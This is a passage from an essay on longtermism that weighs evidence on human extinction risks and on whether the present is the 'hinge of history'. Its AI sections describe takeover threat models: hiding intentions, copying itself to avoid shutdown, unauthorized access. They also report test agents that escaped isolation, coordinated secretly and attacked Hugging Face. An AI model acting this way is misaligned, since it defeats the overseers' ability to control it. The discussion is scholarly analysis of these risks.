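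| Record of survival | Yearly risk that would make survival a 1-in-10 event | Yearly risk that would make it a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 81 years (since the first atomic explosion) | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |

Only surviving species can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species needs before it can make scientific observations. In the simplest, where that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias always less than doubles the limits. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that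 developed science would mostly have done so early, and would find a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. The bias would undermine the limits only if science almost never developed in much less than 200,000 years. The researchers consider this implausible, because chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change.

A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 is roughly 0.01% per century, the lowest figure in the earlier table on the time of perils. So if people could remove the dangers they create themselves, natural risks probably wouldn't prevent the long and safe future that longtermists hope for.

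The method is of little use for judging those dangers. The 200,000 years are evidence only about hazards that existed during that time, and atomic bombs have existed for only the last 81. As the last row shows, if the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons were 1 in 36, humanity would have had a 1-in-10 chance of surviving those 81 years. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 94%. Nobody thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but the evidence for a lower figure has to come from studying the weapons and their effects. For a technology not yet built, t is zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance of having survived so far, whatever the risk is.

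The natural record does help when the same process has already occurred in nature. Some people feared that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have often collided at much higher energies without creating anything that did. No such reassurance exists for an engineered pathogen or a machine more intelligent than people. Even some natural hazards may have changed, because a new disease can now travel by plane, and people in cities depend on distant farms and power stations.

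A low natural risk also does not show that the human-made risk is high. It means that if the total risk is high, most of it is probably human-made, but the total might be low.

### Nuclear war

The highest estimates of deaths from nuclear war depend on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities and industrial sites rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail, and famine kills many more people than the explosions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. If the larger war killed five billion of the world's eight billion people, about three billion would survive. It would be the worst disaster in history, and governments in much of the world might collapse, but it would kill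 a far smaller share of people than the 99% killed in Parfit's smaller war.

These estimates depend on how much burns, how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft, how crops respond to the cold and what the survivors do about food. Researchers disagree most clearly about the soot. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted less soot, spread less widely, and therefore milder effects.

The amount of soot can also determine whether a particular effect of a war adds deaths or prevents them. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates deaths from skin cancer after a war that damages the ozone layer, which normally blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. It estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century if a war between India and Pakistan produced 5 million tonnes of soot. For a war between the United States and Russia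 that produced 150 million tonnes, it estimates as many as 17,000 fewer deaths than without a war, because so much soot would also block ultraviolet light. Both estimates use the world's population in 2000, without subtracting people killed by the fighting or by famine, and both are tiny compared with billions of deaths from hunger. Skin cancer would plainly not kill all the survivors, but the study does not cover other effects of ultraviolet light, so it cannot rule them out.

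Vermeer's team at RAND considered an even worse case, in which someone launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The fires would send up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This is evidence against von Neumann's certainty that a nuclear war would kill everyone. On this point, critics who accuse alarmists of overrating human power are probably right.

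But they are right about the weapons that exist today. Governments owned more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and could build as many again. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks that a nuclear war, though unlikely to cause extinction directly, would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with any other threat. For example, survivors struggling to grow food could not deflect an asteroid.

### Pathogens, climate and combined disasters

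Natural disease seems unlikely to end humanity. It contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them.

Engineered pathogens are more worrying because they are not limited to what has evolved in nature. Advances in biology are also making dangerous work cheaper and less dependent on rare expertise. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. They feared that people, animals and plants would have little defence against such bacteria. Nobody had yet made them, so earlier epidemics offer little reassurance.

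Very few people would want to kill everyone, but some have wanted something close to it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s, hoped to wipe out all of humanity except its own several thousand members. Even this plan would not have caused extinction if a few thousand people are enough to revive the species.

Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, Vermeer notes in Scientific American. His team nevertheless judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction they identified was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an attacker would have to reach them too. Other researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites consider extinction from a biological weapon alone extremely unlikely, but do not rule it out. Numerical estimates vary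 widely, and nobody can check them against a past case. An engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions or brought down governments is much easier to imagine than one that killed everybody.

Climate change is more likely to cause mass death and perhaps collapse than extinction. Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from it very low, although Kemp and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers had left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". The RAND team agreed that ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But they concluded that deliberate, industrial-scale interference with the atmosphere, far more drastic than today's emissions, could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable. This would be an immense undertaking that nobody could carry out by accident, but the possibility contradicts the idea that the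 planet is too robust for humans to ruin.

Disasters might also combine. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions, and a pandemic after a nuclear war would spread while hospitals and governments were in ruins. But ÓhÉigeartaigh calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats at once. He suspects that the greatest direct danger comes from technologies that nobody has developed yet. This is speculative, but the claim that humans will never have the power to destroy themselves is also a prediction about future technology, and it covers a much longer time.

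### Artificial intelligence

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI might contribute to a global catastrophe. It could make war more destructive or more likely to escalate. It could speed up dangerous research in other fields, such as biology. Or people could lose control of a system with superhuman abilities, which might harm them because it was indifferent to their survival. Researchers discuss this last possibility most and connect it most directly with extinction.

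Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, looking at how it might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They had expected that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not completely out of the question, and added that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves".

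They also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- an objective that involved causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

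The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It criticised the RAND team for assuming that a system much more intelligent than they were would use only the three methods they had thought of. It also argued that they had asked the wrong question, because an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction later by any means.

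The comparison with Rotterdam is imperfect because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and had factories and a government behind it. But the Observatory is right that losing control is different from extinction and requires much less. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition even if every human survived it. The RAND study therefore cannot settle how large the existential risk from AI is. The study's demanding conditions remain relevant to extinction, since an AI in power would still need the goal of killing people and the ability to operate without them.

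### Checkpoints

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al., 2023), four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, grant that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause human extinction, but consider it extremely unlikely. They argue that people would have many chances to stop an AI before it reached that point.

They first reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. The spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and many of the animals that died were surely more intelligent than plants. When one species does wipe out another, they say, it competes for the same resources, hunts the other species or changes the environment the other needs. Current AI does none of these things. People supply its electricity and chips, it cannot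 physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many power plants and data centres to build for it.

An AI could get rid of people and keep running only if machines did all the work it depends on, including mining, shipping, making chips and maintaining power stations. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards a fully automated economy would give people a chance to stop, which Richards and colleagues call a checkpoint. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and they say people should do everything they can to prevent it. Until machines can replace human workers, they think a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people, just as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

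That comparison also suggests that an AI's dependence on humans may not be enough to protect them. People need plants, but they have cleared forests and driven many plant species to extinction. An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but mass death and a permanent loss of freedom would still be possible.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the checkpoints argument and separate the checkpoints that come before someone builds a superintelligence from those that come after. They have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably obtain money and resources, gain unauthorized access to systems, and anticipate any attempt to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,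 once asked whether people wouldn't notice a hostile AI and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that by the time people noticed, the AI might have copied itself elsewhere or become so embedded in power grids and banks that they would hesitate to turn it off.

This reply is more convincing about control than about extinction. A machine might take charge of an economy through persuasion, but persuasion would not quickly give it a robot workforce. Richards and colleagues could accept that a superintelligence might outwit everyone and still say it would need people for many years. But they would then have to admit that people might have no real chance to intervene at the later checkpoints they describe.

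Swoboda and colleagues consider the choice whether to build a superintelligence more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the solution to an all-powerful doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one". This would work only if people recognised a dangerous system before building it and everyone capable of building it held back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. AI models have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and researchers still understand little of how the models work inside. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, but none did.

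Although that appeal failed, laboratories might still stop if the danger were much more obvious. But the checkpoints argument shows only that people could stop, and someone who calls extinction extremely unlikely has to believe that they would. The optimists therefore rely on human power at least as heavily as the people they criticise, since they expect competing companies and governments to recognise a danger in time and agree to give up something they want.

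### Whether AI would seek power

The checkpoints matter less if AI systems would never try to take power. Many people fear that they would because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. On this view, an AI with an ordinary goal might try to take control because control would help it achieve that goal.

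The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this into a longer argument. He claims that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and have strong incentives to do so, but that safe agents will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use. He argues that some of the unsafe agents will then seek power over people, and that humanity will eventually lose control altogether.

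In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may find something useful and still not pursue it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Instrumental convergence would support Carlsmith's conclusion only if it implied that many intelligent agents would probably seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that its leading defenders have not established it.

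Some of them cite systems that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but thinks they involve very simple systems and small errors. He notes that language models understand a great deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model can describe the right action in conversation without reliably taking it when carrying out a task. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals might hide them.

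His criticism of the mathematical argument is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, for most possible ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. In three-quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, the agent must stay on to get the highest reward, so "most" agents would avoid shutdown.

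Thorstad replies that this only counts possible goals, and training does not pick goals at random. Someone who could help an old lady across the street might instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four acts are crimes, but that does not give a decent person a 75% chance of committing one. To predict what an AI will do, one has to know how it acquired its goals. He also points out that in Turner's sense an agent has more power when it is better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent could want power in order to save whales.

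These objections weaken a common argument that AI will try to disempower humanity, but they do not show that AI is safe. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some dangerous systems seek power, and a single sufficiently capable one might be enough. People could also deliberately give an AI a destructive aim, and Thorstad's reasoning about what machines would want on their own does not apply there.

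In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking task broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and states that OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

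This is some evidence against Schmidt's confidence that people would notice in time, and it shows that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. It is not evidence that the agents wanted to rule anyone. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents could not have kept their own computers running without people, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened.

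## Whether our own time is as important as it seems

Even if humans can destroy themselves, the time when they are most likely to do it, or best able to prevent it, may be centuries away. Most generations have not decided the fate of the species, and people who think theirs will may be giving too much weight to what they see around them. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that people who write about modern issues, and especially about AI, should assume that they don't live in a particularly important period of history, just as astronomers don't assume that the Earth occupies a special place in the universe.

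*Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the calculation behind this rule. DeBoer supposes that humanity is about 250,000 years old and will last another 50,000, and asks how likely a life of about 100 years is to coincide with the decisive events. That life takes up 1 part in 3,000 of the total. But the total depends on humanity lasting another 50,000 years, which people who worry about extinction doubt.

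### What makes a time influential

Parfit made the kind of claim that deBoer distrusts. He wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history," and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill, one of the founders of longtermism, observed in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit had mostly just asserted this. He examined the claim and concluded that it was probably false. His paper is the most exact version of the charge that people overrate their own time.

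MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good a person could do if they spent a given amount of resources directly then, rather than investing them. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have kept him out of politics, was highly influential in this sense even if she did nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill would call a pivotal time but not an influential one. Influence also varies between people alive at the same time, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic cannot take the opportunities open to a rich foundation.

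On this definition, the hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live. MacAskill suggests reading "among the most influential" as "among the top million". People who believe in the time of perils or in an approaching value lock-in are usually committed to something like this hypothesis.

### The odds before any evidence

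MacAskill starts from a rule that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, people should reason, before looking at the evidence, as if they were randomly chosen from everyone in some group. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else about herself should give herself a 1-in-54,000 chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people.

To apply the rule to influence, MacAskill needs to know how many people there will be. Over the billion years, or ten million centuries, that the Earth should stay habitable, even a billion people per century would add up to ten thousand trillion. If humanity also settles 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, the total reaches a trillion trillion, or 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

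10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush from a well-shuffled pack three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would still be one in 100 million, which is about as likely as winning a lottery.

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The usual measure of strength is the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. For the alarm at the dam, it was 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives its odds after the evidence.

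A prior of 1 in 100 million means odds of 1 to 99,999,999, and a probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from the first to the second takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. It would take eight independent alarms like the one at the dam to provide that much evidence. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The evidence for a hinge consists of informal arguments about technologies that mostly don't exist yet, and he doesn't see how those arguments could be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

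Ordinary evidence can overcome a factor of 10 million. Anyone who reads the winning lottery numbers in a newspaper is right to believe them despite odds of that size, because a newspaper that made a mistake would be very unlikely to print those particular numbers. MacAskill therefore has to show that mistakes about the hinge of history, unlike the newspaper's, would tend to produce the specific belief that we are living at it.

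### The ordered deck

Any particular order of cards from a shuffled pack has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, but a player who sees an ordinary jumble has no reason to doubt what she sees. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. A shuffled pack was as likely to produce this order as the jumble, but an unshuffled pack could easily produce it. So even if she had thought there was only a one in a million chance that nobody had shuffled, that is now a much better explanation than a lucky shuffle.

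MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is very unlikely in itself and some fairly plausible error would make it seem true. He thinks the hinge of history is such a claim, because

P(reasoning badly) × P(this seems to be the hinge, if reasoning badly)

is much larger than

P(reasoning well) × P(this seems to be the hinge, if reasoning well).

Suppose a woman is 99% sure she reasons well about history, and that bad reasoning would make an ordinary time look like the hinge of history only once in 100 cases. The probability that she reasons badly and gets this impression is 1 in 10,000. If she reasons well, she gets the impression only if she lives at the hinge, which has a prior probability of 1 in 100 million. Bad reasoning is therefore about 10,000 times as likely to be the explanation.

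MacAskill names two biases that could produce the error. One is salience. People see their own time vividly, take the past for granted and cannot picture future institutions and inventions. His example is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty in ancient China, who urged his ruler to annihilate the rival lords and unify the world. "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages," Li Si told him. Qin did unify China, so the moment was important, but few people today would call it the most important in ten thousand ages.

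The other is confirmation bias. MacAskill admits that people like him and Parfit want the world to do more to prevent extinction, and it would help their cause if everyone believed the risk was high. They may therefore collect arguments for that belief and neglect those against it.

People in other periods also had good reason to think they lived at the hinge of history. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill listed the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. He reasoned that if only one of the last hundred centuries gave people this impression falsely, having it now carries a Bayes factor of at most 100. He also mentioned exaggerated fears of trains, bicycles and nuclear power, but called these anecdotes. Nobody can say how large the bias is without a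 study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology, which he hoped someone would carry out.

### Whether influence keeps growing

In his second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, MacAskill considers a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help humanity. He thinks she should have passed her money on to people living now rather than spend it herself. She would have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously from piles of straw. She knew nothing of supervolcanoes and could have done nothing about them. She probably also thought slavery was natural and torturing heretics was just.

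MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began seriously studying the ethics of creating people only after Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has grown because knowledge has grown, and knowledge will keep growing, later people will be more influential than we are. MacAskill points out that nobody yet has a good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits, or knows how large a disaster civilization could recover from. The answers could change what a donor should do.

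The moral half of this argument is open to doubt. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin suggests that there may be no moral progress, only changing moral fashions, so that recent societies seem better to us because they think more as we do. MacAskill had noticed this problem in 2019. If a Victorian wanted the future to follow Victorian values and knew how we live, she might well have preferred to spend the money herself, even badly, rather than leave it to us.

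### Mogensen's correction

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had tested a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that an astronomical number of people will live after us, whereas Parfit called the present decisive because those people might never exist. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time, and preventing extinction would no longer be urgent.

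Mogensen proposes replacing the assumption that the future will be vast with the assumption that its expected size is vast, which is compatible with a serious risk of early extinction. This changes the prior far more than one might think. Suppose that a party will have either 10 guests or 1,000, with equal probability. The expected number is 505, but a guest's chance of being the host's favourite is half of 1 in 10 plus half of 1 in 1,000. That is about 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 505, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the party is small.

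The same holds for humanity. Let N be the number of people still to live, counting those alive now, in millions. If N were known to equal n, the self-sampling assumption would give each person a 1-in-n chance of being among the million most influential of them. Since nobody knows N, we have to average over its possible values:

P = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

The prior should be the expected value of 1/N, which is easily mistaken for 1/E(N), the reciprocal of the expected number. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case N is 7,700. This possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior, which is about 13 trillion times as large as one in a million trillion.

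The next table repeats his calculation for smaller chances of extinction, assuming that a trillion trillion people will live if this generation is not the last.

| Chance that this generation is the last | Prior of being among the million most influential people still to live | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million trillion | 110,000 trillion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 77 million | 8.6 million |
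| 0.1% | 1 in 7.7 million | 860,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 770,000 | 86,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |

Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction removes nearly all of the astronomical improbability of living at the hinge of history. The case would still need a Bayes factor of 8,600, which is a lot for informal arguments to provide, so the correction doesn't show that we live at the hinge.

MacAskill's answer is that nearly all of the added probability comes from the possibility that nobody comes after us, in which case we would rank high in influence mainly because there would be no later people to compare us with. Parfit also believed that if humanity survives the next few centuries, trillions of later people will have had less influence than we had. The prior probability both that humanity survives and that we are exceptionally influential is still as low as before. In March 2020 MacAskill added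 a note to his earlier post saying that he had meant this combined claim.

But a prior that low also affects estimates of the danger itself. An extinction risk of just 1% this century would be more than 140 times the average risk per century, about 0.007%, that would give humanity an even chance of lasting a million years. Someone who starts out almost certain that our time is not exceptional must therefore conclude, before learning anything about nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, that either the present risk is minute or humanity has no long future. For this reason, Ord objected in a comment on the 2019 post that MacAskill's approach "proves too much". The number of people who might live in other galaxies should not affect estimates of how dangerous a virus is.

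### A prior that favours early times

Ord preferred a different prior. A permanent lock-in or an extinction can happen only once. If its chance is the same in every century before which it hasn't happened, it is more likely to happen in the first century than in the thousandth. When nobody knows that chance, a rule from the mathematician Laplace can be used: if something has not happened in n periods, the probability that it will happen in the next is 1 in n + 2. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be about 1 in 2,000.

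Ord prefers to count lives rather than centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which gives a prior of about 5%, or half that under a variant of the rule that he prefers. Either figure is thousands of times higher than those in MacAskill's post, and modest evidence could raise it above 10%.

MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results elsewhere. The first person to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on when one starts counting, since starting from the origin of our species, of farming or of computers gives a different n. If exactly three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters, although one of them must be. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because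 one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later.

Neither prior is clearly right, which weakens MacAskill's argument because his conclusion depends on near-certainty that something like his uniform prior is correct. Someone who gave Ord's 5% prior only a one-in-five chance of being right would still start with a probability of 1%.

### What is visibly unusual about the present

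Some of what makes our time unusual is plain fact. At least 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion more are to come, we are among the first 100 billion or so, and the chance of a randomly chosen person being that early is one in ten trillion. Anyone who believes in this vast future has already accepted most of the coincidence. If the million most influential people all live in this early group, being one of them is a further coincidence of only 1 in 100,000.

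Some philosophers think we should instead take our early position as evidence that the future will not be vast. This is the doomsday argument, and it gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely. MacAskill rejects it because he thinks we should also give more prior probability to possible worlds with more people, which cancels the effect.

He takes two other facts seriously. The first is that everyone now lives on one planet. A single disaster could therefore reach them all, a donor controls a larger share of total resources than she would in an interstellar civilization, and anyone can contact almost anyone else at once, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. The second is that the economy is growing unusually fast. World output grows by about 3.5% a year, and if it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times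 today's output. Rapid growth must therefore be brief. People are most likely to come across dangerous inventions, which may decide the future, while technology is advancing quickly.

MacAskill considers growth the best argument for the hinge, and says that both facts should move people a long way from the prior. But he thinks the facts suggest only that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, not that they live now. Humanity may stay on Earth for thousands of years, and even a civilization spread across the solar system could exchange messages within hours. Growth could stay high for centuries. Fast growth also makes long-term planning harder, which reduces what a far-sighted donor can achieve.

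In 2019 he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the figures "very made-up". His prior was much lower, but the visible facts had led him to raise it by a factor of 100 or more. He also thought longtermists should devote significant resources to this century's dangers whether the probability was 30% or 0.1%.

### MacAskill's change of mind

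By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He described his old argument as an "outside view", on which the future should resemble the past and any claim to live at a special time is improbable. The alternative, the "inside view", is to reason from the particular forces at work. In early 2020, for example, someone who followed the exponential spread of the coronavirus could see that the world was about to change, even though the usual course of events suggested otherwise.

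MacAskill said he had been informally comparing the inside and outside views for years, and that the inside view had done better on the pandemic, solar power and AI. He also gave a reason to think the next five to ten years are special. Companies are increasing their spending on AI so fast that it is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That shift can happen only once, and it should bring unusually fast progress.

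*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. In the interview he imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day.

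He had come to think that evidence of this kind was much better than he had thought, and that the people who relied on it were more trustworthy, though he had found no flaw in the mathematics of his old argument. That evidence has weaknesses. He kept no formal score of the forecasts and said he wished he had. The successful ones he remembered came partly from his own community and covered a few years at most, so they are weak evidence of anyone's ability to judge what will matter in a million years. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his views. His earlier warning about confirmation bias applies here too.

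Still, people can measure trends in spending and computing power, which they could not do with Li Si's arguments. If progress in AI slows sharply, MacAskill will lose his main reason for thinking these years are special. He also has not concluded that the present is always more influential if AI arrives sooner. Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, lists a January 2026 article by him and Mia Taylor titled *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

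### Giving now or giving later

MacAskill defined influence as he did to answer a practical question, whether people who want to help humanity should spend their resources now or invest them for later. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return exceeds the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of that economy grows about sevenfold in that time. Waiting 200 years would use up almost none of a future that might last a billion years.

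Later donors may also know more. MacAskill imagines someone who has a 60% chance of making the right decision about how to use her money, and could leave the decision to someone with an 80% chance. She should do so even if a quarter of the money were lost in the process, since 80% of the remaining three-quarters is still 60%. He also counts recruiting other altruists as investment, so saving money isn't the only alternative to spending it.

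These gains depend on the fund surviving. If war, theft or disloyal trustees had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. The expected 17,000-fold gain would shrink to about 2,300-fold. The sevenfold gain in its share of the economy would disappear. That share may matter more if later donors have to compete with governments and companies for influence. Extinction would make the fund worthless, so a donor who thinks the risk is high in the next few decades has less reason to wait.

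Mogensen found a more basic problem with using the history of influence to decide when to give. Suppose that a sum of money did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether people spent it or invested it, and does 10 units today either way. The good that direct spending can do has risen tenfold, as in MacAskill's second argument, but that rise is no reason to invest. A donor has to compare spending now with investing now, but MacAskill mostly compared direct spending at different times.

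Mogensen also doubted that MacAskill had drawn a clear line between investment and direct spending. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a society's values through its religious institutions as direct spending. If investment meant any use of money for a distant benefit, everything longtermists do to protect the far future would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between investing and spending directly.

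Much of the astronomical improbability is irrelevant to the practical question. A donor today can't reliably send money a million years ahead, so it doesn't matter to her whether someone will be more influential then. MacAskill accepts this and suggests comparing the present with the next thousand years. Snodin supposes that those thousand years contain one 20-year period in which it would be best to spend. The prior probability that we are in it is 1 in 50. One piece of evidence as strong as the alarm at the dam would raise that to about 1 in 6.

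MacAskill would still object that if savings could reach a more influential later time, a longtermist should save for it, even if the present is enormously influential too. That is a good reason to save some money but not all of it, because the first money spent on a neglected danger usually does more than later money, and nobody knows when the best time will come. The objection also matters only to people deciding when in all of history a spare sum would do the most good. The villagers below the dam could strengthen the wall this spring without believing that their dam mattered more than any other.

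## Whether effects on the far future can be foreseen

Some predictions about the far future are easy. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney is confident that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars and fewer than 10^100. He can also predict that if he shines a laser pointer at the sky, in a billion years some photons will be crossing a region of distant space that would otherwise have had none. Neither prediction helps anyone who wants to improve the future, because people can't change the number of stars and don't care where the photons go. Longtermists have to predict that the distant future will go better if people now do one thing rather than another, which is harder.

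In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody has good reason to believe that any act now available will noticeably improve the world a billion years from now, so effects at that distance should have no influence on decisions. He chose a billion years because many longtermist calculations count lives over periods at least that long. The smallest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, 10^14 future people, covers only a million years, so a reader could accept his conclusion and keep their estimate. He thinks people should stop considering the future at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but doesn't claim to know where.

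### Infinite effects

His first argument is from physics. Someone who raises a hand moves particles, which move other particles, and the effects never quite stop. If the universe lasts forever, chance fluctuations may eventually produce new galaxies whose inhabitants those effects will reach. A photon displaced by the raised hand might set off a future astronomer's instrument and make her career. Another might give a diplomat cancer and so lead to a war. On this view, almost every act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

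Suppose that giving a million dollars to a good charity has a benefit of m in the ordinary future, and that spending it on burning down the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog has a benefit of n. If we add the infinite effects, the totals are

m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞

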